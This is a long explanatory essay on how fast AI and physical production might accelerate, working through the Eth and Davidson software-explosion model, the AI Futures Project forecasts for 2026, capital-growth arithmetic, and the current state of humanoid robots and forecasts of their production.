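Taken literally, this can't be right, because HLMI already includes every task in an occupation. It might make sense if respondents pictured HLMI as machines that can do *nearly* everything, with a few jobs left over. Machines would then have to remain unable to do those jobs after five centuries' worth of research, including research on robots. Customers' preference for a human can't explain why those jobs remain, because the definitions exclude it.

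The respondents' examples make this reading harder to believe. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that the FAOL group named as among the last to become automatable into standard job categories. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, then the sciences with 77, health care with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. The two largest categories contain the people who do research and development. If their jobs are the last to be automated, AI systems can't be doing nearly all research decades earlier, and the feedback loop in the explosion argument lacks the automated research it needs.

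The surveys seem to contain two pictures of the future, each consistent on its own. In one, machines master every task around the middle of the century and technology accelerates soon afterwards. In the other, research is among the last work that machines master, so any acceleration that depends on automated research also comes late. AI researcher is next to last in the paper's full list of milestones, after HLMI and just before FAOL. The contradiction comes from combining the acceleration in the first picture with the late automation of research in the second.

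The questions about the aftermath don't help to choose between the pictures, because respondents answer them assuming that HLMI exists, whenever it arrives. The 8 and 20 years should therefore be counted from whatever date a reader expects HLMI. A reader who gives the FAOL answers some weight, and so expects machines that can do everything in 2057 or 2067 instead of 2047, should expect the acceleration and the vastly better machines later too. The only exception is an acceleration that begins before HLMI. Its timing depends on when machines can do AI research, which is where models of a software-driven takeoff start.

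## Calculating how long a software-driven takeoff would last

A software intelligence explosion could begin once AI does all the research that improves AI software, even if machines cannot yet do physical tasks such as wiring a house. As in Bostrom's equation, how long it lasts depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought, uses a simple model to weigh effort against difficulty. The model starts with AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which is close to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone, and holds the stock of chips fixed from then on.

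### From diminishing returns to a number of months

In their illustration, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. The pace stays the same if the doubling takes four papers, twice as many as before, because the workforce has also doubled.

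Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Cumulative research means all the work done so far, and software has doubled when the same chips produce twice as much useful thinking, whether from more copies of the AI or more capable ones. If S is the level of software and R is cumulative research, then

S ∝ Rʳ

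For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Since AI does all the research, its capacity has also doubled in the meantime, and the time needed changes by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. The table shows how long it then takes to complete three, five and ten doublings.

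| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | 3 doublings (8 times better) | 5 doublings (32 times) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 7 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 1 | equally long | 9 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 12 months | 30 months | 13 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 21 months | 8 years | 256 years |

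At r = 2, the doublings take 3 months, 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on. However many there are, together they never take more than 3 / (1 − 0.71), or about 10 months. If r stayed at 2, software would therefore become infinitely good within a year. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, so r has to fall at some point.

Eth and Davidson see no reason why that point should lie just above human level. They expect developers to train the first AI that automates AI research with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that software could still become much more efficient at learning. If software has room for ten doublings before r suddenly drops from 2 to 0.5, the eleventh would take about 20 days instead of 3, because cumulative research would have to grow fourfold instead of 1.4-fold. The twelfth would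 take 39 days and the thirteenth 78. The explosion would be fading within months, but by then the software would be thousands of times more productive than at the start.

Progress can also be rapid for a while when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, and progress keeps slowing after that. They guess that the best AI systems today improve by a similar amount each year, partly because of better chips and larger budgets. But the year of progress in the example would start from AI that can already do all AI research.

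### How long the first doubling takes

All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. For r = 2, the total is 3.4 times that length. The total cannot be less than twice that length for any value of r, because the workforce only doubles with each doubling of software.

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, a compromise between two measurements for language models. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

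They suggest that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI does the research. They reason that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that train a leading model today could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Within a few years, the number could be many millions. If each copy matched a top human researcher, these AI researchers would far outnumber the people now working on the most advanced AI.

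But the first such AI may be slow. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect efficiency improvements to shorten this time soon afterwards, but until then software might improve little faster than it does now. If the first doubling takes six months, the r = 2 case lasts 20 months in total, compared with three and a half months if the first doubling takes one month.

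The feedback argument in the AI Impacts surveys is that progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. This requires only a modest r. For AI software, ten times today's pace would mean doubling about every 18 days. Starting from three-month doublings, software would reach that pace within five years if r stayed at about 1.06 or higher. However, respondents were judging technology as a whole, and faster software may not speed up other fields equally.

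### What past research says about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research has grown. Eth and Davidson give a rough example for computer algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They warn readers not to rely on this estimate, because counts of programmers and graduates are a poor measure of research on algorithms.

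The research group Epoch AI has made more careful estimates for particular fields, using the number of researchers to measure effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to modern AI, and they add that preliminary work at Epoch suggests r is at least as high for language models. But the image-recognition estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about nine months when r is 2.4 and about six years when r is 0.8.

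Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. Epoch's image-recognition figure covers only training efficiency, so they allow up to a doubling of r for later improvements, such as better fine-tuning and tools that help a finished model work. They allow perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. These two adjustments give a range for r of about 1 to 4. Finally, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past software research benefited from growing computing power, which research on fixed hardware would lack.

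None of the three adjustments was measured, and any one of them could determine whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold of 1. Halving the image-recognition estimate, for example, lowers it from 1.4 to 0.7. The final range runs from 0.5 to 2, which is proportionally as far below the threshold as above it. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion on fixed hardware is reasonably likely but that nobody can be confident either way, and their range supports no stronger conclusion.

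Whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. With a first doubling of three months, ten doublings take 23 months at r = 1.1 and 43 months at r = 0.9. Progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, but both would bring a thousandfold improvement within four years. The times differ much more towards the ends of the range for r. The same improvement takes ten months near the top and more than two centuries near the bottom.

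These calculations also assume that r stays the same as research accumulates. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption by pointing to transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. They admit that this evidence is indirect, since it concerns production rather than research, and that some other relationship might describe AI better.

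### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

The most serious objection to the calculation is that researchers also need to run experiments. To test a new training method, they have to train a model with it, which takes chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research effort E is

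E = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p)

where L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and the elasticity is 1 / (1 − p). The equal weights are only for illustration. The table starts with L and C both at 1 and shows how much research effort grows when labour grows but computing power doesn't.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
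|---|---|---|
| Infinite (labour fully replaces chips) | 5.5 | 500 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the pace of research. With an elasticity of 1, adding labour always speeds up research, but doubling the AI workforce increases research effort only 1.4-fold. The time for each doubling of software then changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − ½), so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. In the r = 2 case, which took ten months before, software now doubles every three months at a steady rate.

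Eth and Davidson first reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given standard, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that standard on the same chips. In the formula, C then grows along with L, and the original calculation holds again. This works as long as researchers can learn what they need from experiments of the same standard. If they must test every idea on models as capable as the latest ones, experiments need more computing power as the software improves, which offsets the reduction.

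Evidence can partly settle whether small experiments are enough. OpenAI found that it could predict certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast how a known design will perform at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that they can pick the best of several new designs without building large versions, because the design that performs best when small may not perform best when large.

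AI researchers could also get more from each experiment. They might catch errors before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare the findings with everything else known. Eth and Davidson expect these gains to be large, but many can happen only once. If errors ruin half of all experiments, eliminating them doubles the useful results but allows no further gain, whereas an explosion requires gains that continue through many doublings.

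Another option is to move to research that needs fewer chips. Work on prompts, fine-tuning and the tools around a model usually takes much less computing power than training a new one. Eth and Davidson even consider a return to AI that programmers design explicitly rather than train. That would avoid the bottleneck entirely, but machine learning has largely displaced this approach, and it would have to improve a great deal.

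The historical record doesn't settle the dispute, because computing power and the number of researchers grew together while software improved. Researchers may have caused most of the improvement, or they may mainly have been exploiting each new generation of chips. Larger machines may also have made it worth trying new algorithms that would have been useless on smaller ones. If so, that supply of easy discoveries would stop on fixed hardware, and returns might diminish faster than in the past. Eth and Davidson suggest studying whether advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, depended on growing hardware.

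### Waiting for training runs

A discovery doesn't improve the AI workforce until someone builds it into a working model, which can take months of training for the largest models. In the r = 2 case, the third doubling takes only a month and a half, which is shorter than a two-month training run. If every doubling from the third onwards needed its own two-month run, ten doublings would take about 21 months instead of 10.

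That is close to a worst case, since one run can include several improvements. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, and they would have a strong reason to, because a model that took months to train might be out of date when it was finished. In Eth and Davidson's example, efficiency rises 30-fold after a two-month run. Developers could make the next run a third as long, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one.

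With this solution, developers use some of the efficiency gains for speed instead of capability, so the models improve less with each run than the raw efficiency figures imply. The AI Futures Project first simulated these training runs in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that doing so reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff in their model.

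### Models in which hardware grows too

Chips will keep improving after AI takes over the research. Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, allowed for growth in spending, hardware and software together. He measured takeoff from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and his median was about three years. Most of the acceleration he modelled therefore comes before the later calculation's starting point. Adding ten months for the explosion to his three years would give the time from 20% automation to AI far beyond human ability, not just the time after full automation.

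The AI Futures Model tracks the leading project's effective compute, which is its growing computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding and at research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Coding ability and the supply of chips determine how many experiments the project can run, while research taste determines how much it learns from each one.

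This division explains why the automated coder comes before the SAR in the project's milestones. A company with unlimited coding capacity could code every experiment its staff thought of, but it would still need chips to run them and people to choose which to run. Once AI also has better taste than the best researchers, each experiment yields more. A takeoff can therefore happen in the model even when chips are scarce, as long as taste keeps improving well beyond the human range. How far taste can improve is hard to know, because there are no superhuman researchers to measure.

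When it launched in December 2025, the model estimated how close AI was to automating coding by using time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and colleagues later called this method serviceable but weak, because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

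### The forecasts of April, August and November 2026

Each of the project's forecasters adjusts the model's settings and then applies their own judgement. The table shows the dates by which each forecaster gave the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
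| Brendan Halstead | not given | not given | January 2029 |

In April, the AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The forecasters also moved their dates for top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier.

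For August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They preferred uplift and assumed that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

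log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, half a year later than his overall median.

The forecasters disagree much more about late dates than about their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Halstead by 2050, and Lifland by 2070. All of these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns.

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report on progress at Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance of under 4% of that much acceleration by November. They now all expect a SAR during 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

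They compared several methods of dating the SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Projection of how much research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
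| Projection of staff's own estimates of AI's help | mid-2028 |

A toy model by Davidson also puts the SAR in 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests, because several rely on evidence from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, or if staff overstate how much AI helps them, more than one of the dates will be too early. The earliest date is also the least robust. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later, because those runs grow more slowly.

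Lifland and colleagues point out that a research acceleration of 1.7 is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. In the formula for research effort above, with an elasticity of 1, the same acceleration would require 2.9 times the labour. But an acceleration of 1.7 doesn't rule out chips becoming a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 5.7 times the labour would also make research 1.7 times as fast, which is already close to the ceiling of 2. Only accelerations well above 2 would be evidence against a ceiling that low.

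The model's failure to anticipate the acceleration also affects how much to trust its account of what follows. Lifland and colleagues examined possible explanations, including wrong settings and missing parts of the model, but reached no firm conclusion. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential takeoff models and compare their predictions with events. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions some outside work, a simplified version of the AI Futures Model published by one of METR's researchers, but that version stops at the near-full automation of AI research, so it can't be used to check how long the takeoff lasts afterwards.

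### From SAR to superintelligence

The November probabilities do place some limits on that length. TED-AI can also do AI research, so it should normally count as a SAR. If TED-AI arrives before 2028, both milestones fall within the fourteen months after the update, so they are less than fourteen months apart. Each forecaster's probabilities therefore imply at least a 35% chance that AI will go from automating AI research to matching top experts in nearly everything in under fourteen months.

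Superintelligence (ASI) is harder to date. Davidson's toy model gives about a year from November 2026, but only if a software explosion happens, which is disputed. The r calculation can't show how long ASI would take by itself, because it gives only the time for each doubling of software, and nobody knows how many doublings separate a SAR from ASI. With r = 1 and a first doubling of three months, ASI would take 9 months if it required three doublings and two and a half years if it required ten. With r = 0.7, three doublings would take a year and ten would take 13 years.

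Even people who expect rapid progress disagree with the November forecast. On thezvi, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. Mowshowitz thinks the report shouldn't have moved the forecasters so far, because AI companies had already been describing similar progress. He warns that when progress feeds on itself, small differences in how quickly it accelerates can shift the dates greatly.

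## Working out how fast machines could expand physical production

At the end of a software takeoff, AI might design a better factory than any engineer, but people or machines would still have to pour the concrete, install the equipment and supply the power. HLMI and FAOL both include physical work like this. Much scientific research also involves physical work, such as running experiments.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that growth depends on some physical tasks that are hard to automate, and works out when people would keep doing them. If computing power has a ceiling, people keep these tasks as long as automating them costs enough. If computing power grows forever, people keep them only if at least one essential task cannot be automated at any cost. In that case, an expensive robot hand would delay full automation but not prevent it.

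### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) divides the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by talking an inexperienced electrician through each connection. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If it took three years, output would more than double each year.

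David Manheim thinks the estimate in *The industrial explosion* relies too heavily on worker quality following a normal distribution, according to a comment under the post on the forum LessWrong. If the best workers are many times better than average, directing everyone else to work as they do would raise output by much more than estimated. But this works only if the best workers are better because of knowledge that AI can pass on, rather than steady hands or better equipment.

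Robots then replace the human workers. Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, robot factories and the equipment they depend on could copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products with atomic precision. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

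Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined robot factories "quickly covering all of the Nevada desert" (quoted in Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI*). How quickly depends on how long production takes to double. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would cover about 110 million square feet, or 10 square kilometres. Nevada is about 28,000 times larger, which is 15 doublings. That would take 15 years at one doubling a year, or less than four months at one a week.

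### What the analogies can support

Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, so the estimates rely on comparisons, including one with wartime industry. Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after sudden jumps in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
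| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

These figures show that output of one product can more than double every year. They are weaker evidence that all physical output could rise tenfold, because wartime governments took factories and workers away from other products, for example by switching car plants to making tanks.

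Payback times are more directly relevant to self-copying. If a factory earns back its full cost in a year and its owners spend all the earnings on another factory, the number of factories doubles every year. But earnings depend on prices, and the thousandth factory might have to sell its goods for far less than the first.

Biology provides the fastest examples of physical things copying themselves, such as fruit fly populations, which can double in days. *The industrial explosion* treats biological doubling times as an upper limit on speed, but a LessWrong reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such analogies weak evidence by themselves, because nobody knows whether they apply to AI. Flies also have an advantage over factories because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have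 already made, while a factory's suppliers have to start with ore.

### The calculation

A simple formula avoids the choice of analogy. If labour no longer limits output, the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and robots, grows at the rate

s·(Y/K) − d

where s is the share of output reinvested, Y/K is yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s = 0.5, Y/K = 1/3 and d = 5%, the rate is 11.7% a year, and capital doubles in about 6 years. Raising Y/K to 1 increases the rate to 45%, and the doubling time falls to about a year and a half. (These are continuous rates, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate.)

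| Share reinvested | Y/K = 1/3 | Y/K = 1 | Y/K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 90% | 2.8 years | 10 months | 5 months |

The top left figure is close to today's world, which reinvests about a quarter of its output and has capital worth roughly three years of output. If Y/K stays constant, output grows at the same rate as capital, so replacing every worker with a machine would not be enough for explosive growth. At today's Y/K, growth of 30% a year would require reinvesting about 94% of output. With half reinvested, Y/K would have to be about 0.6 for explosive growth, 1.5 for yearly doubling, and 72 for weekly doubling. At 72, capital would produce its own value about every five days.

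Output per unit of capital (Y/K) could rise if factories ran for more hours. A plant with a single 40-hour shift is idle for three-quarters of the week, and robots working 20 hours every day would run it 3.5 times as long. But steelworks and chip plants already run around the clock, and houses and roads, which make up much of the world's capital, would produce little more.

More labour for each machine would help too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts capital's share of all earnings at about a quarter. In the standard formula that goes with a constant share, Y/K rises with labour per unit of capital to the power of three-quarters, so tripling it takes about 4.3 times as much labour:

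3^(1/0.75) ≈ 4.3

But the extra workers would be robots, which are capital too. If they cost as much as all existing capital, adding them would triple output but also double capital, so Y/K would rise only from 1/3 to 1/2. For Y/K to get near 1, robots would have to cost much less than the equipment they operate.

The research firm IDTechEx forecasts that the average humanoid robot will cost about $37,000 in 2030, down from $114,700 in 2024 (Malinga, 2026, *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality*). A robot that works a third as fast as a person, for 20 hours a day and 300 days a year, would do about 2,000 hours' worth of human work a year. At $20 an hour, that work is worth $40,000, so the robot would pay for itself in about a year, not counting power and repairs. A robot a tenth as fast as a person would take about three years. Both estimates assume that the robot can do the job and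 that having many robots doesn't push down the price of the work.

The reinvested share, s, could also change. In most countries, much of the saving that finances new capital comes from wages, so automation could reduce its own funding by cutting wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point where saving from physical capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation needs. Before that point, an s of 0.5 would depend partly on saving by people who were losing their wages.

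The formula gives steady exponential growth if its values stay constant. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how growth could speed up if the data the economy generates makes more tasks automatable. For example, if capital's productivity rises with output to the power of 0.1, each doubling of output raises productivity by 7%, and ten doublings of output double it. Each doubling of output then takes slightly less time than the last, and mathematically output becomes infinite within a finite time. As with the software calculation, some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

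### Waiting for plants, power and permits

The formula also assumes that investment starts producing at once, but factories must first be built. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory takes 6 to 9 months in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. Plants for advanced chips often take several years to reach full production, and getting permits and large grid connections can also take several years.

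If each investment takes T years to start producing, the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = s·(Y/K)·e^(−gT) − d

because the new capital that starts up today comes from the smaller output of T years ago. The table keeps s at 0.5 and d at 5%.

| Wait before production | Doubling time at Y/K = 1 | Doubling time at Y/K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | less than 2 months |
| 9 months | 2.1 years | 5 months |
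| 2 years | 2.8 years | 10 months |
| 5 years | 4.2 years | 18 months |

The more productive capital becomes, the more the wait to build it matters. With a five-year wait, making capital ten times as productive still leaves the doubling time at more than a third of what it was. Forethought's yearly doubling is therefore hard to reconcile with today's Western building times unless the ratio of annual output to capital (Y/K) rises far above 1. Yearly doubling would be easier to achieve at Chinese building speeds, or if robots worked on building sites day and night. The slowest necessary input could still hold back the rest, so a country that built robot factories in months might still have to wait for chips.

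Parts for the robots look like less of a problem. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each major part with what a humanoid needs. Makers of cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring could easily supply 10 or even 100 times today's robot production. The tightest constraint is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lowers a motor's speed and increases its force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. Reducers don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

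Those comparisons concern millions of robots, but a billion would need a large share of the world's electricity. Epoch AI suggests, as one starting assumption, that an AI worker needs the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which draws about 700 watts. If a robot's body used another 500 watts, a billion robots working 20 hours a day would use about 8,800 terawatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. The chips would also have to come from plants whose capacity is already in demand for data centres.

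New power plants could in principle keep pace. Epoch AI describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy could double in weeks if it had plentiful robot labour. But this is only one industry, and the design wouldn't reduce the wait for permits.

Total energy sets a firmer limit. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled along with output, it would equal all that sunlight after 12 or 13 doublings, and waste heat would make the planet unlivable sooner. Yearly doubling could therefore last about a decade on Earth, and weekly doubling about three months, unless production needed much less energy per unit of output or moved into space.

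### What robots can do in 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots perform 14 tasks without human control. For each task, they rated the best robot available, whatever its shape.

| Stage in early 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
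| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do best where the surroundings are controlled or small errors do no harm. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles objects from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, but in an area without people. The best furniture-assembly robot Rivière and Denain found holds one type of plank in place while a person drives the screws.

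Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot that has practised one task in one setting. Laundry is a partial exception, because a robot from the company Physical Intelligence folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Speed matters less. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but one that is three times slower and works 20 hours a day does almost seven hours' worth of human work.

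Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) predicts that the speed of progress will depend on high-quality training data and on combining it with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. This affects whether a software takeoff would solve robotics quickly, because better algorithms could learn more from the same data, but gathering more data requires robots, which take time to build.

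Experiments by Anthropic give some idea of how much general intelligence helps robots. Language models supervised a separate program trained to turn camera images and instructions into the movements of a robot arm. On tasks the program could already do, earlier models interfered so much that it lost most of its performance. With the best recent models it keeps most of its performance, but still does worse than it does alone. The strongest models do help with tasks the program can't do alone. So smarter models are becoming useful for controlling robots, but their intelligence doesn't yet replace training in movement.

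Some roboticists doubt that the present approach will work at all. Fortune (2025) describes a California summit where more than 2,000 people discussed humanoids and what they still lack. *Учени*, an account of the event in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that participants also heard the view of iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks that today's humanoids will never learn real dexterity, however much companies spend on training them.

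### Forecasts for robots

Forecasts of humanoid production vary widely. IDTechEx expects shipments to approach 1.8 million a year by 2036. Goldman Sachs expects about 6.5 million humanoids by 2035, according to Darth Sahara's *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (2026). AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports that the research firm Berg Insight forecasts 26 million a year by 2040. Denain and Rivière estimate that production was about 16,000 in 2025 and was doubling every six months. The IDTechEx and Berg Insight figures imply that production will double more slowly, about every year and a half. Denain and Rivière also consider the current pace unreliable, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

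These forecasts change quickly. Goldman Sachs has tripled its figure for 2030. TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming* calculates that Grand View Research's latest market forecast is almost four times its previous one for the same year. The article also quotes Elon Musk's prediction that robots will outnumber people. He has an interest in that view because his company Tesla makes humanoid robots.

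Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids manufacturers could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, a question closer to the industrial explosion. They suppose this happens at the end of 2027, when production is about 200,000 a year and growing 2.5-fold annually. If demand speeds up growth as much as in their closest historical cases, production reaches 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Allowing for the time to build factories and make reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints), they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

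Forecasters are fairly confident about some nearer steps. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters give a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 by then. Such a robot could still be slow and unreliable. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one professional forecaster calls humanoid robots experimental, and another, Yann Rivière, points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a great many robots. Rivière's comment isn't independent of the Epoch AI reports.

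The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, devoted a recent wave of its panel to robotics. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its best-known date, a median of 2050 for AGI. That definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so the date is not a forecast of full automation. Even so, it is later than the AI researchers' date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones.

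Driving is one physical job that machines have begun to take over. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster expects autonomous vehicles' share of ride-hailing to roughly double every year, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030. He warns that an accident followed by a regulatory backlash could stop growth for a year. On his trend, a year without growth would halve the 2030 share.

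### How long a tail physical work could explain

Slow production can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL in the surveys, because both are about feasibility. Slow progress in inventing capable and cheap robots could explain some of it. But to explain all 69 years in the 2023 survey, robots would have to remain inadequate until 2116, even though AI would have been able to do robotics research since about 2047. Robots already handle unfamiliar laundry in unfamiliar homes, so a delay of one or two decades seems easier to defend than a delay of seven.

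Slow production matters because it could delay adoption. The table shows how long after 2030 manufacturers would take to build a billion robots if none wore out. The starting rates are within Denain and Rivière's ranges for a surge in demand, and three years is the average doubling time they found across all types of robot.

| Robots made per year in 2030 | Production doubles every year | Production doubles every 3 years |
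|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 8 years | 21 years |
| 10 million | 6 years | 14 years |

Billions of people do physical work, so a billion robots that each did one person's work would not replace them all. If capable robots arrived 15 years after AI could do all thinking tasks, and production then followed the slowest path in the table, there would be a billion robots 36 years after AI reached that point. If capable robots took only two years to arrive and production followed the fastest path, there would be a billion after eight years.

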